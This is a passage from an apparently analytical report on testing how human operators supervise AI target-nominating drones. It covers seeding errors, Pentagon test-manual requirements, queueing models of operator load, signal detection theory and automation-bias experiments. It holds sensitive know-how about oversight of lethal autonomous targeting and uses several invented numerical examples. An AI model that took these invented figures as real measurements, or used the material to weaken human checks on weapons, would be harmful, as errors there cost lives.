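
The hardest choice is how often to seed errors. In laboratory search tasks, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. With a high seeding rate, operators learn to expect errors, look harder for them, and miss a smaller share, but they may also start to veto correct nominations.

In an invented example, testers seed a trial with extra wrong nominations, raising their share from 5% to 30%. The operators become suspicious, so they catch 95% of wrong nominations instead of 80%, but they also veto 12% of correct ones instead of 4%. If the testers combined these new rates with the machine's real error rate of 5%, they would predict wrong strikes on 0.25% of nominations and lost targets on 11.4%, when the real rates are 1% and 3.8%.

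It is safer to keep the total share of wrong nominations close to the rate expected in service and collect more trials. If testers seed errors in 2% of nominations, they need 2,500 nominations to get 50 seeded errors, which takes about 14 hours at three nominations a minute. Ten operators could share the work, each spending under an hour and a half at the console and seeing about five seeded errors.

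For a machine that is wrong on only 0.1% of nominations, however, even a 2% seeding rate is 20 times the natural error rate. Testers could test separate groups of operators at seeding rates of 2%, 5% and 10% and compare their catch rates. If the catch rate falls steadily as errors become rarer, it is probably lower still at 0.1%, but testers cannot tell from these trials how much lower.

Seeded errors should come at random intervals, because operators would soon notice the pattern if every fiftieth nomination were wrong. Testers should also keep the seeding rate secret and wait until the end of the trials to reveal which errors they planted, since each one revealed earlier would put the operator on guard.

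The trial record needs a field that marks seeded errors. Testers must leave seeded errors out when they calculate the machine error rate, *m*, because they chose how many to add. They can use seeded errors to estimate the catch rate, *c*, but only if these are about as hard to spot as natural ones. Once testers have recorded enough natural errors, they can check this by comparing the catch rates for the two kinds.

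### What the Pentagon's test manual requires

The rules on human-machine integration in Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, require operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected limits. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. If a system rarely fails, testers can hardly measure this unless they seed errors.

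The manual lists accuracy, response time and workload as things to measure, but it describes workload as how much work the system can handle, not how much effort the operator makes. Elsewhere it calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", without specifying which measures to use or what scores would be acceptable. It also requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. For earlier stages of development, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" critical to avoiding costly rework. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its performance justifies.

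The manual is more specific about independent test data. Developers use training data to build a model and validation data to tune it, and they share an ordinary test set with the testers. Developers must never see the independent test set, which must not contain any example from the other sets. It has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar conditions and inputs that may be erroneous, and it should grow over time. If the developers had trained the drones' software on the simulated village that the testers used, a low error rate might mean only that the software had memorised the village.

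The manual's rule concerns data for the AI model. Operators may also recognise a village from their own training, so testers should separately record which scenes each operator has already seen.

Testers must also "enable timely detection of data drift". Drift is a change over time in the inputs that a machine receives, for example when snow falls or the enemy starts painting its trucks differently. Analysts can detect drift by comparing new images with the sensor input saved in trials, even when they don't yet know which nominations were correct. That is valuable in war, where the ground truth may take weeks to establish or never become known.

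The manual requires programme managers to plan for this after fielding and to set criteria that trigger new tests. Some managers may not be ready to do so. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether their AI projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

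The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The term does not refer to an operator supervising a weapon. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. It would cover software that learned to recognise tanks from labelled photographs, but not a route planner on the same drone that learned by reinforcement. The general testing requirements of Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the whole weapon.

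The Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, promised in the manual to extend it once test procedures for the excluded kinds of AI had matured. In July 2026, the department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 edition with no changes. A revision may follow, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, though it did not specifically mention this one.

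## How operator load affects failure rates

In the drone example, the operator catches 80% of wrong nominations, but that rate holds only at the load testers used when they measured it. At one nomination a minute, an operator can zoom in on every image. At three a minute, the same person may have to decide at a glance, and some nominations will expire before anyone opens them. An army that wants to know how many drones to give each operator therefore needs to measure failure rates at several loads.

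### How many drones one operator can handle

The usual first estimate of operator capacity is fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that level.

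Each robot repeats a cycle that lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the operator's time. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to others, so the number of robots that fit into one cycle is

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose each drone requests help every 5 minutes on average, whether for a nomination or for something else, such as a blocked route. If each request takes 20 seconds to handle, the drone works alone for 280 of every 300 seconds, and fan-out is 300/20, or 15 drones per operator.

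With 15 drones, the operator would be busy every second. This would not work in practice, because each request would have to arrive just as the operator finished the last one. Two drones that spot the same convoy will send requests at the same moment, and one request will have to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

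fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested the formula on a simulated attack on enemy air defences, in which each operator supervised four drones. Waiting cut the predicted number of drones an operator could handle by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of which drones needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where the machine acted unless the operator vetoed its choice and few tasks should have had to wait, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without waiting predicted.

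Even the corrected formula assumes that robots work independently. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two vehicles push on the corners of one box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. For tasks like this, the operator's effort can grow faster than the number of robots.

Fan-out also doesn't measure how good the operator's decisions are. An operator who approved every nomination after a five-second glance would have a fan-out of 57 (285/5) but would catch hardly any errors.

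### How long requests wait

A queue model can estimate the waiting time. In the simplest version, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and the operator handles them one at a time, in order, at an average rate of μ per minute. Handling times vary at random too. Engineers call this an M/M/1 queue, and *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) uses it to model robots that leave a swarm for repair. The share of requests that wait longer than *t* minutes before the operator starts on them is

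P(wait longer than *t*) = ρe^(−(μ−λ)*t*), where ρ = λ/μ.

Here ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, which is also the chance that the operator is busy when a new request arrives. The difference μ − λ is the operator's spare capacity. As it increases, backlogs clear faster and long waits become less common.

In the drone example, each request takes 20 seconds, so μ is 3 requests a minute. Each drone adds 0.2 requests a minute, so with ten drones λ is 2 and ρ is 2/3. The share of requests that wait over 30 seconds is then 2/3 × e^(−0.5), or about 40%.

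| Drones | Requests per minute | Operator busy | Average wait | Wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 10 seconds | 12% |
| 10 | 2 | 67% | 40 seconds | 40% |
| 14 | 2.8 | 93% | 280 seconds | 84% |

An operator supervising 14 drones is below the fan-out ceiling, but requests wait almost five minutes on average. At 15 drones, requests arrive as fast as the operator can handle them, and the average wait grows without limit.

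Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, an operator exceeds this limit when the number of drones rises from ten to eleven. The limit is too high for moving targets, because with ten drones two in five requests already wait more than half a minute.

The queue also gives the waiting time for the corrected fan-out formula. With ten drones, the average wait is 40 seconds and the fan-out is 5.7, so ten are too many. With five drones, the wait is 10 seconds and the fan-out is 10.3, so the operator could take more. The fan-out equals the number of drones at between seven and eight drones, about half the original ceiling. Any time the operator takes to notice a request would lower this limit further.

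### What the queue model simplifies

The model assumes that a drone keeps sending new requests while an old one waits. Some drones would instead circle until they got an answer, which slows the arrival of requests just when the operator is busiest. The model also assumes that requests never expire. Changing either assumption makes a large difference:

| Drones | Simple queue: wait over 30 seconds | Drones pause until answered: wait over 30 seconds | Unopened requests expire after 30 seconds: share lost |
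|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 18% |
| 14 | 84% | 49% | 27% |

Expiry shortens the queue because the operator doesn't have to handle expired requests. But with ten drones that fire unless stopped, even an operator who never misjudged an image would let 18% of wrong nominations through.

*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that learn when to join the operator's queue and when to carry on alone. This keeps the queue short, but for a weapon, the risk becomes that it carries on alone when it needs help.

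Waits also depend on how much handling times vary. If every request took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait in the simple queue would halve. Mixed fleets make handling times more varied. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation of such a fleet, in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles while defending an asset against several enemies at once. Combat also produces requests in bursts, for example when a column of vehicles comes into view of six drones. Bursts lengthen waits even if the average number of requests per minute stays the same.

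The operator's speed is probably the least realistic constant in the model. The survey *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) covers queueing models in which a person's handling time depends on how busy they have recently been. Operators may speed up under pressure at first and then slow down as they tire.

Experiments support the model's general prediction. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles past road works, and the average time a request went unattended rose with the number of requests. That time also depended on how operators controlled the vehicle. It was shortest when they planned a path and longest when they guided the trajectory. A better interface can therefore shorten waits even if the number of vehicles stays the same.

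None of these models shows whether a hurried operator misses more errors. Testers have to measure that with real people at the controls.

### Workload in a swarm of about 100 robots

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested large swarms in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In the last exercise, held at the Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021, two teams used small drones and ground robots to search a mock town for targets and hazards. Taranta and colleagues, from one team, report that a single user controlled 174 vehicles. The other team measured workload, and Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

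Two commanders took turns directing swarms of about 100 real and simulated robots through a virtual-reality headset. During 12 shifts, a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. An algorithm used these data to estimate workload every five seconds and classed scores of 60 or more as overload. Overload occurred in 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%), though Adams and colleagues report 3.2%.

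Averaging workload over many hours hides the busiest minutes. On 16 November, when official visitors were watching, the commander launched the swarm at once and then had to free vehicles that were blocking one another. In the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the workload estimates showed overload. If operators let most errors through at such moments, a low average workload is a poor guide to the failure rate.

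The number of vehicles did not determine the load either. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the network was failing and the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. Both commanders also said their workload rose when they had to pick individual vehicles by hand. A log of operator load should therefore record commands, faults and conversations as well as the number of vehicles.

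The 12,181 estimates are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually be. They came from only two people, both of whom had helped build the system, and each estimate used 30 seconds of data, so neighbouring estimates overlapped. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used average values from a model of someone supervising one aircraft for visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. Stress also seems to have raised some of the scores for physical effort. The true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3%.

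The study also measured workload rather than errors. Its targets were printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily, so the commanders had few misidentifications to catch. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase commanders' workload.

### Why completed missions prove little

Adams and colleagues also point out that the commanders completed their missions. A swarm can complete a mission despite many failures because it has robots to spare. At Fort Campbell, simulated enemies disabled many vehicles, and helpers walked through the launch area to revive drones and change batteries. On 17 November, some drones fell from the sky in high winds.

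A successful mission may also simply have had no failures. If wrong strikes in the invented log occurred independently, about 74% of missions would have none. In the other missions, the drones may still destroy every assigned target, so a record of completed missions could include missions with wrong strikes.

An operator who approves everything could have a low workload and still complete missions, because they would have no backlog, face no hard decisions and finish early. Detecting this requires measuring the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the operator catches.

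### Awareness with 5, 10 and 15 drones

An operator must notice a problem to correct it, so awareness is more closely tied to error detection than workload is. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated inspections of five buildings. Each pilot had seven-minute sessions with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. The simulation froze three times per session for SAGAT questions, which tested what the pilot knew about the mission and the drones.

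The paper concludes that pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness. This fits the results for awareness of the mission, where average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 went from 0.76 with 5 drones to 0.71 with 10 and 0.70 with 15. To test their awareness of the drones themselves, pilots were asked how many had stopped, why, and how many would probably stop within a minute. Those scores dropped much more, from 0.86 to 0.63 and then 0.61. Almost all of that drop occurred between 5 and 10 drones, within the range the paper recommends.

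The pilots' own timings help explain this. Xu and colleagues estimated that each drone needed attention every 263 seconds and that dealing with it took about 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out (the number of drones one pilot can handle) of 10.6. They call this an upper bound because real flights would have delays and worse video. At that rate, five drones would keep a pilot busy 47% of the time. Ten would take up 94%, well above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer.

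Fifteen drones would need more attention than one pilot can give. Some pilots stopped improving routes and took manual control less often, leaving more to the software, instead of simply falling further and further behind as the queue model predicts. Dropping work this way keeps an operator's queue short, but a test has to show whether the dropped work mattered.

Each drone inspected an average of 39.6 points in the sessions with 5 drones, 38.2 with 10 and 32.1 with 15. The buildings had only 532 points in total, so if each point counted once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35. The drop at 15 drones may therefore be due at least partly to a shortage of points rather than to operator overload. Testers who compare loads should make sure there is enough work for the largest group of drones.

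The exact scores are uncertain because there were six pilots, with large differences between them. Nobody was shooting at the drones or hiding from them, and the results don't include a count of wrong decisions. One pilot said of real flights that "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator".

### The effect of the previous trial

An operator's response to ten drones may depend on how many they were monitoring a minute earlier. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested this online with 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

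Sixteen people saw clips with 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two between consecutive clips. Compared with when the number stayed the same, their difficulty ratings tended to be at least as high after a small decrease and no higher after a small increase. For example, 12 drones tended to seem harder after 14 than after 10. The other 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16, and their ratings followed a similar pattern for changes of four.

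When the swarm's size changed by eight or more, the effect on ratings disappeared, but participants were less accurate after the swarm grew and more accurate after it shrank. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. People's tendency to pick a number close to their last rating could also explain the result for small changes.

Testers who always start with a few drones and add more could underestimate the workload of large groups. Hunt and colleagues arranged their clips so that every possible change in swarm size occurred equally often. Testers can do the same with load levels and give different operators different sequences. They should also record the load that preceded each trial, because a real swarm shrinks when the enemy shoots drones down and grows when reinforcements arrive.

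The task was much simpler than judging targets. A participant who guessed among the four colours would be right about a quarter of the time, and participants did not have to decide whether a machine was wrong. The study is better evidence for mixing the order of trials than for any limit on the number of drones.

### Errors in simulated combat

Experiments that count errors in simulated combat are harder to find. The review *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007) describes one by Dunlap and colleagues that closely resembles the drone example. Operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones, which proposed targets and routes. The operators could accept a plan, reject it or submit their own.

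Operators killed more objects that were not targets at higher levels of automation. Dunlap and colleagues thought operators had grown used to accepting proposals that were usually correct. Their final design allowed four drones per operator. The review does not break down the wrong kills by number of drones, so the experiment links them to automation and not directly to load.

Another experiment in the review varied operators' workload during a simulated attack on air defences. Under low workload, operators did well whichever decision aid they had. Their performance fell under high workload, and the experimenters estimated that one person could handle five combat drones. Testers who compared two decision aids only under low workload might therefore wrongly conclude that the choice of aid made no difference.

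Other estimates in the review range up to 12 Tomahawk missiles per operator, when operators managed only the missions and the missiles flew themselves. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubt that such figures are comparable, because the studies differed in how they defined control and in how much the machines did alone. The experiments are also about 20 years old, so their results are a poor guide to current drones.

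Computer models can cover more combinations of conditions than experiments can. Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, simulated a fighter pilot flying one aircraft while commanding drones, and ran 1,000 trials per condition. The model predicted that a pilot could command up to three drones against four enemies with acceptable workload, and that workload would peak during heavy communication. But this was a constructive simulation, so the chances that a pilot overrides a drone, or that a drone survives an encounter, were inputs. The model cannot show how many errors a live pilot would miss when workload peaks.

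### Fitting a curve of failure against load

Testers can measure the effect of operator load by setting it at several levels and counting failures at each. They should do this instead of comparing quiet and busy moments in a free-running battle, because busy moments also tend to have more smoke, more vehicles and more confusing images. Operators might miss more errors in those conditions even if they had plenty of time.

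In this invented trial every request is a nomination, and operators see 200 wrong nominations at each level:

| Drones | Nominations per minute | Wrong nominations approved | Share approved | Wrong strikes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 of 200 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 of 200 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 65 of 200 | 32.5% | 2.7 |

The last column assumes that 5% of nominations are wrong. With 14 drones instead of 5, the operator gets 2.8 times as many nominations but makes about nine times as many wrong strikes per hour, because the operator also misses a larger share of the errors. The 80% catch rate used so far would correspond to ten drones.

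A common way to fit a curve to such data is logistic regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*,

where *p* is the share of wrong nominations that operators approve and *x* is the number of nominations per minute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 whatever the load. Here the odds of approving a wrong nomination are 1 to 9 with five drones and 1 to 4 with ten. Each extra nomination per minute therefore multiplies the odds by 2.25, which makes *b* about 0.8. For 12 drones the curve predicts that operators would approve about 26% of wrong nominations.

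The curve should not extend past the loads that testers tried. At four nominations a minute the formula gives 56%, but an operator who spends 20 seconds on each nomination can handle only three a minute. Either many nominations would expire or the operator would have to work differently.

Operators also differ, and a total of 20 missed errors could come from one careless operator or from 20 operators who missed one each. Every operator should therefore work at every load level, and the model should let *a* vary by operator. If one operator's errors also rise much faster with load than everyone else's, *b* should vary too.

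Evaluators should plot wrong vetoes and expired nominations as separate curves against operator load. An overloaded operator might approve everything to clear the screen, or veto everything to be safe. These opposite reactions could partly cancel out in the combined failure rate, making load seem to matter less than it does.

Most of the testing time goes to the low-load levels. If 5% of nominations are wrong, testers need 4,000 nominations to show operators 200 wrong ones. That takes about 67 hours at one nomination a minute and 24 hours at 2.8 a minute. The whole trial would need about 124 hours at the console, or about 12 hours each for ten operators.

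### When operators have too little to do

In practice, people with very little to do get bored and stop paying attention, whereas under the queue model an operator with fewer requests always does better. Cummings and Mitchell point out that awareness can fall under low workload as well as high, and that an operator who has lost track may take from seconds to minutes to notice a drone in trouble. The survey of queues cites the Yerkes–Dodson law, the psychological rule that people perform best at moderate levels of arousal. If it applies to drone operators, failures would be most common when load is very low or very high.

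A logistic curve with only *a* and *b* can only rise or fall, so it cannot show a failure rate that is high at both very low and very high load. Testers can add a term in *x*², which lets the curve bend into a U, but they also need data from very quiet sessions. At one nomination every ten minutes, with 5% of them wrong, an operator would see a wrong nomination every 3 hours and 20 minutes on average. Collecting 200 wrong nominations would take about 667 hours. Many short sessions would be a poor substitute for long ones, because boredom takes time to develop.

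The OFFSET study found no underload. The lowest workload score was 28.7, just above the underload threshold of 25. This is not surprising, since commanders in the exercise were directing a swarm for a few hours at a time. Underload could be more likely in the crew of an air-defence battery, who may watch an empty sky for much longer.

The machine could take over tasks when the operator is busy and return them when workload drops. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, simulated this for an operator who watched intelligence from several unmanned vehicles for threats and changes. Taking tasks away to reduce workload could also reduce the operator's awareness. Returning them after a fixed time was better for workload, but returning them at a set threshold was better for awareness. Rusnock also found that the right target range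 depends on where the task lies on its curve of performance against workload, so designers need at least a rough curve before they set the thresholds.

Testers should also include sudden changes, such as a quiet hour followed by five nominations in one minute. The average load over that hour would be low, so a curve based on hourly averages would predict few failures. But the operator would be bored when the burst began, and in the experiment by Hunt and colleagues, accuracy fell after a large jump in the number of drones.

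## How operators respond to a machine that is sometimes wrong

Operators adjust to the machine's errors as well as to their workload. If the machine rarely makes mistakes, they may stop looking for them. If they have just seen it label a cow as a rocket launcher, they may reject correct nominations for the next hour. Improving the machine can therefore change the catch rate even if the operator's screen stays the same.

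### Judgement and willingness to veto

An operator can reach a high catch rate through good judgement or simply by vetoing a lot. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, distinguishes the two. The theory assumes that nominations vary in how suspicious they look to the operator. Wrong nominations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because a farm truck can resemble a launcher and a real launcher can look odd from above. The operator vetoes any nomination that looks more suspicious than some threshold.

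The measure of judgement is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-veto rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 4% becomes −1.75. With the invented catch rate of 80% and wrong-veto rate of 4%, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.75), or about 2.6. An operator who could not tell right from wrong nominations would veto the same share of both and have a d′ of 0.

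Operators with the same d′ can still produce very different results if their thresholds differ. These invented figures are for 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong:

| Operator (d′ about 2.6) | Catch rate | Wrong-veto rate | Wrong strikes | Lost targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to veto | 60% | 1% | 20 | 10 |
| Running example | 80% | 4% | 10 | 38 |
| Quick to veto | 90% | 10% | 5 | 95 |

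Teaching operators what launchers look like should raise d′, whereas ordering them to "be more careful" may only change their threshold for vetoing. In the earlier invented trial with many seeded errors, operators caught 95% of wrong nominations and vetoed 12% of correct ones. Their d′ was 2.8, so they had become much more willing to veto but only slightly better at telling wrong nominations from correct ones.

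The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. An ideal operator vetoes a nomination when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a wrong nomination as for a correct one, where

β = [(1 − *m*) / *m*] × (cost of a lost target / cost of a wrong strike)

and *m* is the machine error rate. When 5% of nominations are wrong, the part in square brackets is 19. The threshold in the running example corresponds to a β of about 3.2, so this operator acts as if one wrong strike were as bad as about six lost targets. A commander who thinks the right number is 50 should want a much lower threshold.

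Testers need a fair number of errors to calculate d′. An operator who catches all of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Testers commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, which gives 20.5/21, or about 98%. The value of d′ then depends partly on the correction, so small differences in d′ between operators who catch every error mean little.

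### When most vetoes are mistaken

In the running example, the operator vetoes 78 of every 1,000 nominations, of which 40 are wrong and 38 are correct. The operator vetoes only 4% of correct nominations, but 49% of the vetoes are mistaken because there are 19 times as many correct nominations as wrong ones.

Suppose engineers then cut the machine error rate to 1% and the operator behaves as before. Among 1,000 nominations, the operator catches 8 of the 10 errors but also vetoes about 40 of the 990 correct nominations, so about five out of six vetoes let a real target go. An operator who learned this after each mission would probably start to veto less.

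Vetoing less would also be sensible. If the operator still counts a wrong strike as six times as bad as a lost target, the ideal threshold rises, which lowers the catch rate to about 58% and the wrong-veto rate to below 1%. Compared with keeping the old threshold, lost targets fall from about 40 to about 8 per thousand, but wrong strikes rise from 2 to about 4. The machine makes a fifth as many errors as before, but wrong strikes have dropped only from 10 to about 4. A tester who assumed that the catch rate would stay at 80% would have predicted half that many.

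The fall in the catch rate also doesn't prove that the operator has become lazy or too trusting. An operator is too trusting only if the machine's error rate and the consequences of a wrong decision don't justify a threshold that high.

### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

Machine and operator also tend to fail on the same cases. In another invented version of the example, half the scenes are easy and half are hard, perhaps because of rain or camouflage:

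| | Machine error rate | Errors the operator would miss | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scenes | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Hard scenes | 9% | 35% | 3.15% |
| Average | 5% | 20% | 1.6% |

Multiplying the two averages, 5% and 20%, gives 1.0% wrong strikes. The true figure is 1.6%, because nine out of ten machine errors occur in the hard scenes, where the operator misses most. In general,

true rate = (average machine error rate × average miss rate) + covariance,

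where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from scene to scene. Here it adds 0.6 percentage points.

The formula *m*(1 − *c*) still works if testers measure the catch rate, *c*, on the machine's own errors. Those errors come mostly from hard scenes, so the operator misses 32% of them and *c* is 68%. Testers who spread seeded errors evenly over easy and hard scenes would measure 80% and underestimate the number of wrong strikes. Seeded errors therefore need to look like natural ones and occur in the same mix of easy and hard scenes.

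The operator and the drone are likely to make the same mistakes when the operator sees only the drone's images. If netting hides a vehicle's shape from the drone's camera, it also hides it from a person looking at the same picture. A second view, from another drone or another kind of sensor, could help the operator more than extra time with the first image.

The dependence can also reduce wrong strikes. If the machine erred more often in scenes that people find easy (9%) than in hard ones (1%), only 0.4% of nominations would end in wrong strikes. Both averages would be unchanged. A buyer choosing between two machines with equal error rates should therefore prefer the one whose mistakes people can more easily spot.

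### False alarms, missed targets and the 70% rule

The machine also has a threshold for nominating targets. If engineers program the drones to nominate anything that looks faintly like a launcher, the drones will miss fewer targets but make more wrong nominations. Researchers distinguish compliance, an operator's readiness to act on an alert, from reliance, the readiness to assume that all is well when there is no alert. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance (the "cry-wolf" effect), while frequent missed targets reduce reliance.

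*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested how the balance of false alarms and misses affects student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, with an alert that was right only 75% of the time. The alert made equal numbers of false alarms and misses in one experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in another. The pilots complied with the alert less when it made more false alarms, but they detected conflicts more accurately and kept the cursor on target better, probably because they could ignore the display while the alert was silent.

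Wickens and Colcombe took this as support for designs that err towards false alarms. The case is weaker for weapons, because a false alarm in a cockpit usually takes only a glance to check, while a wrong nomination can kill someone if the operator approves it. Their experiments also showed no benefit from adding a middle level of alert for uncertain cases, so testers shouldn't assume that a drone's confidence figure will help the operator.

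The best-known rule about how reliable an aid must be also dates from 2007, when Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments on diagnostic aids, which tell a person whether something is present. They estimated that below about 70% reliability, people tended to do worse with an aid than without one. A bad aid can do harm because people keep using it. Wickens and Colcombe describe people who depended on aids that were less than about 75% reliable when they would have done better to ignore them.

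The 70% figure should not serve as a pass mark for a weapon. Reliability in these experiments meant the share of all the aid's judgements that were right, including when it gave no alert. The 95% in the drone example is the share of nominations that are right, so it leaves out missed targets. The share of right judgements also depends on how common targets are. If only 1% of images contain a target, an aid that never gives an alert is right 99% of the time but finds no targets. An aid that is right 80% of the time might help a novice but not an expert who is right 95% of the time.

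A good aid may also help much less than it could. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid that had a d′ of about 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if targets were present in half the cases and it favoured neither answer. It also gave an estimate of its certainty. If a person and an aid err independently, the best way of combining their evidence gives

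d′ (team) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²),

so a person with a d′ of 2 and this aid could together reach 3.6. The real teams came closer to the least efficient of the models that the researchers used for comparison, and were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. They appear to have underused the aid.

### Whether people follow wrong advice about aircraft

Operators can accept machine advice they should have rejected (automation bias) or reject advice they should have accepted (algorithm aversion). The Patriot crew that fired on a Tornado its computer had misclassified fits the first description, and the Vincennes crew, which disregarded correct data, fits the second. A few such cases cannot show which mistake is more common, so researchers have turned to experiments.

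The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft with some features partly or wholly hidden. They had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to decide whether the aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

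People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice in about 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among beginners, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. Other factors had small effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate at which people changed their answers by about 1.7 percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by 3.5.

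The switching rate is a poor measure of bias, though. It counts good changes along with bad ones, and it includes rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and gave no reason to switch. The theory also describes beginners as averse to AI advice, yet the most knowledgeable people switched even less often. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. The share of their switches that led to a correct answer rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70%.

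In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

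Those totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%). Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

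Cadets seem less prone to automation bias in this task, but the reason is unclear. They had more training in AI, they were better at recognising the aircraft (77% correct during practice, against 52%), and they took the test three years later. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and volunteers may be more careful than their classmates.

The result for algorithm aversion is much less secure. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. They say they selected rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But each cadet had five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes about 520 rounds with advice across all cadets, and the analysis includes 516. The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which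 the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms, and the true rate of aversion could be far lower.

### Strikes on a replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI system for recommending targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received information from either the AI or human intelligence officers and decided whether to approve strikes.

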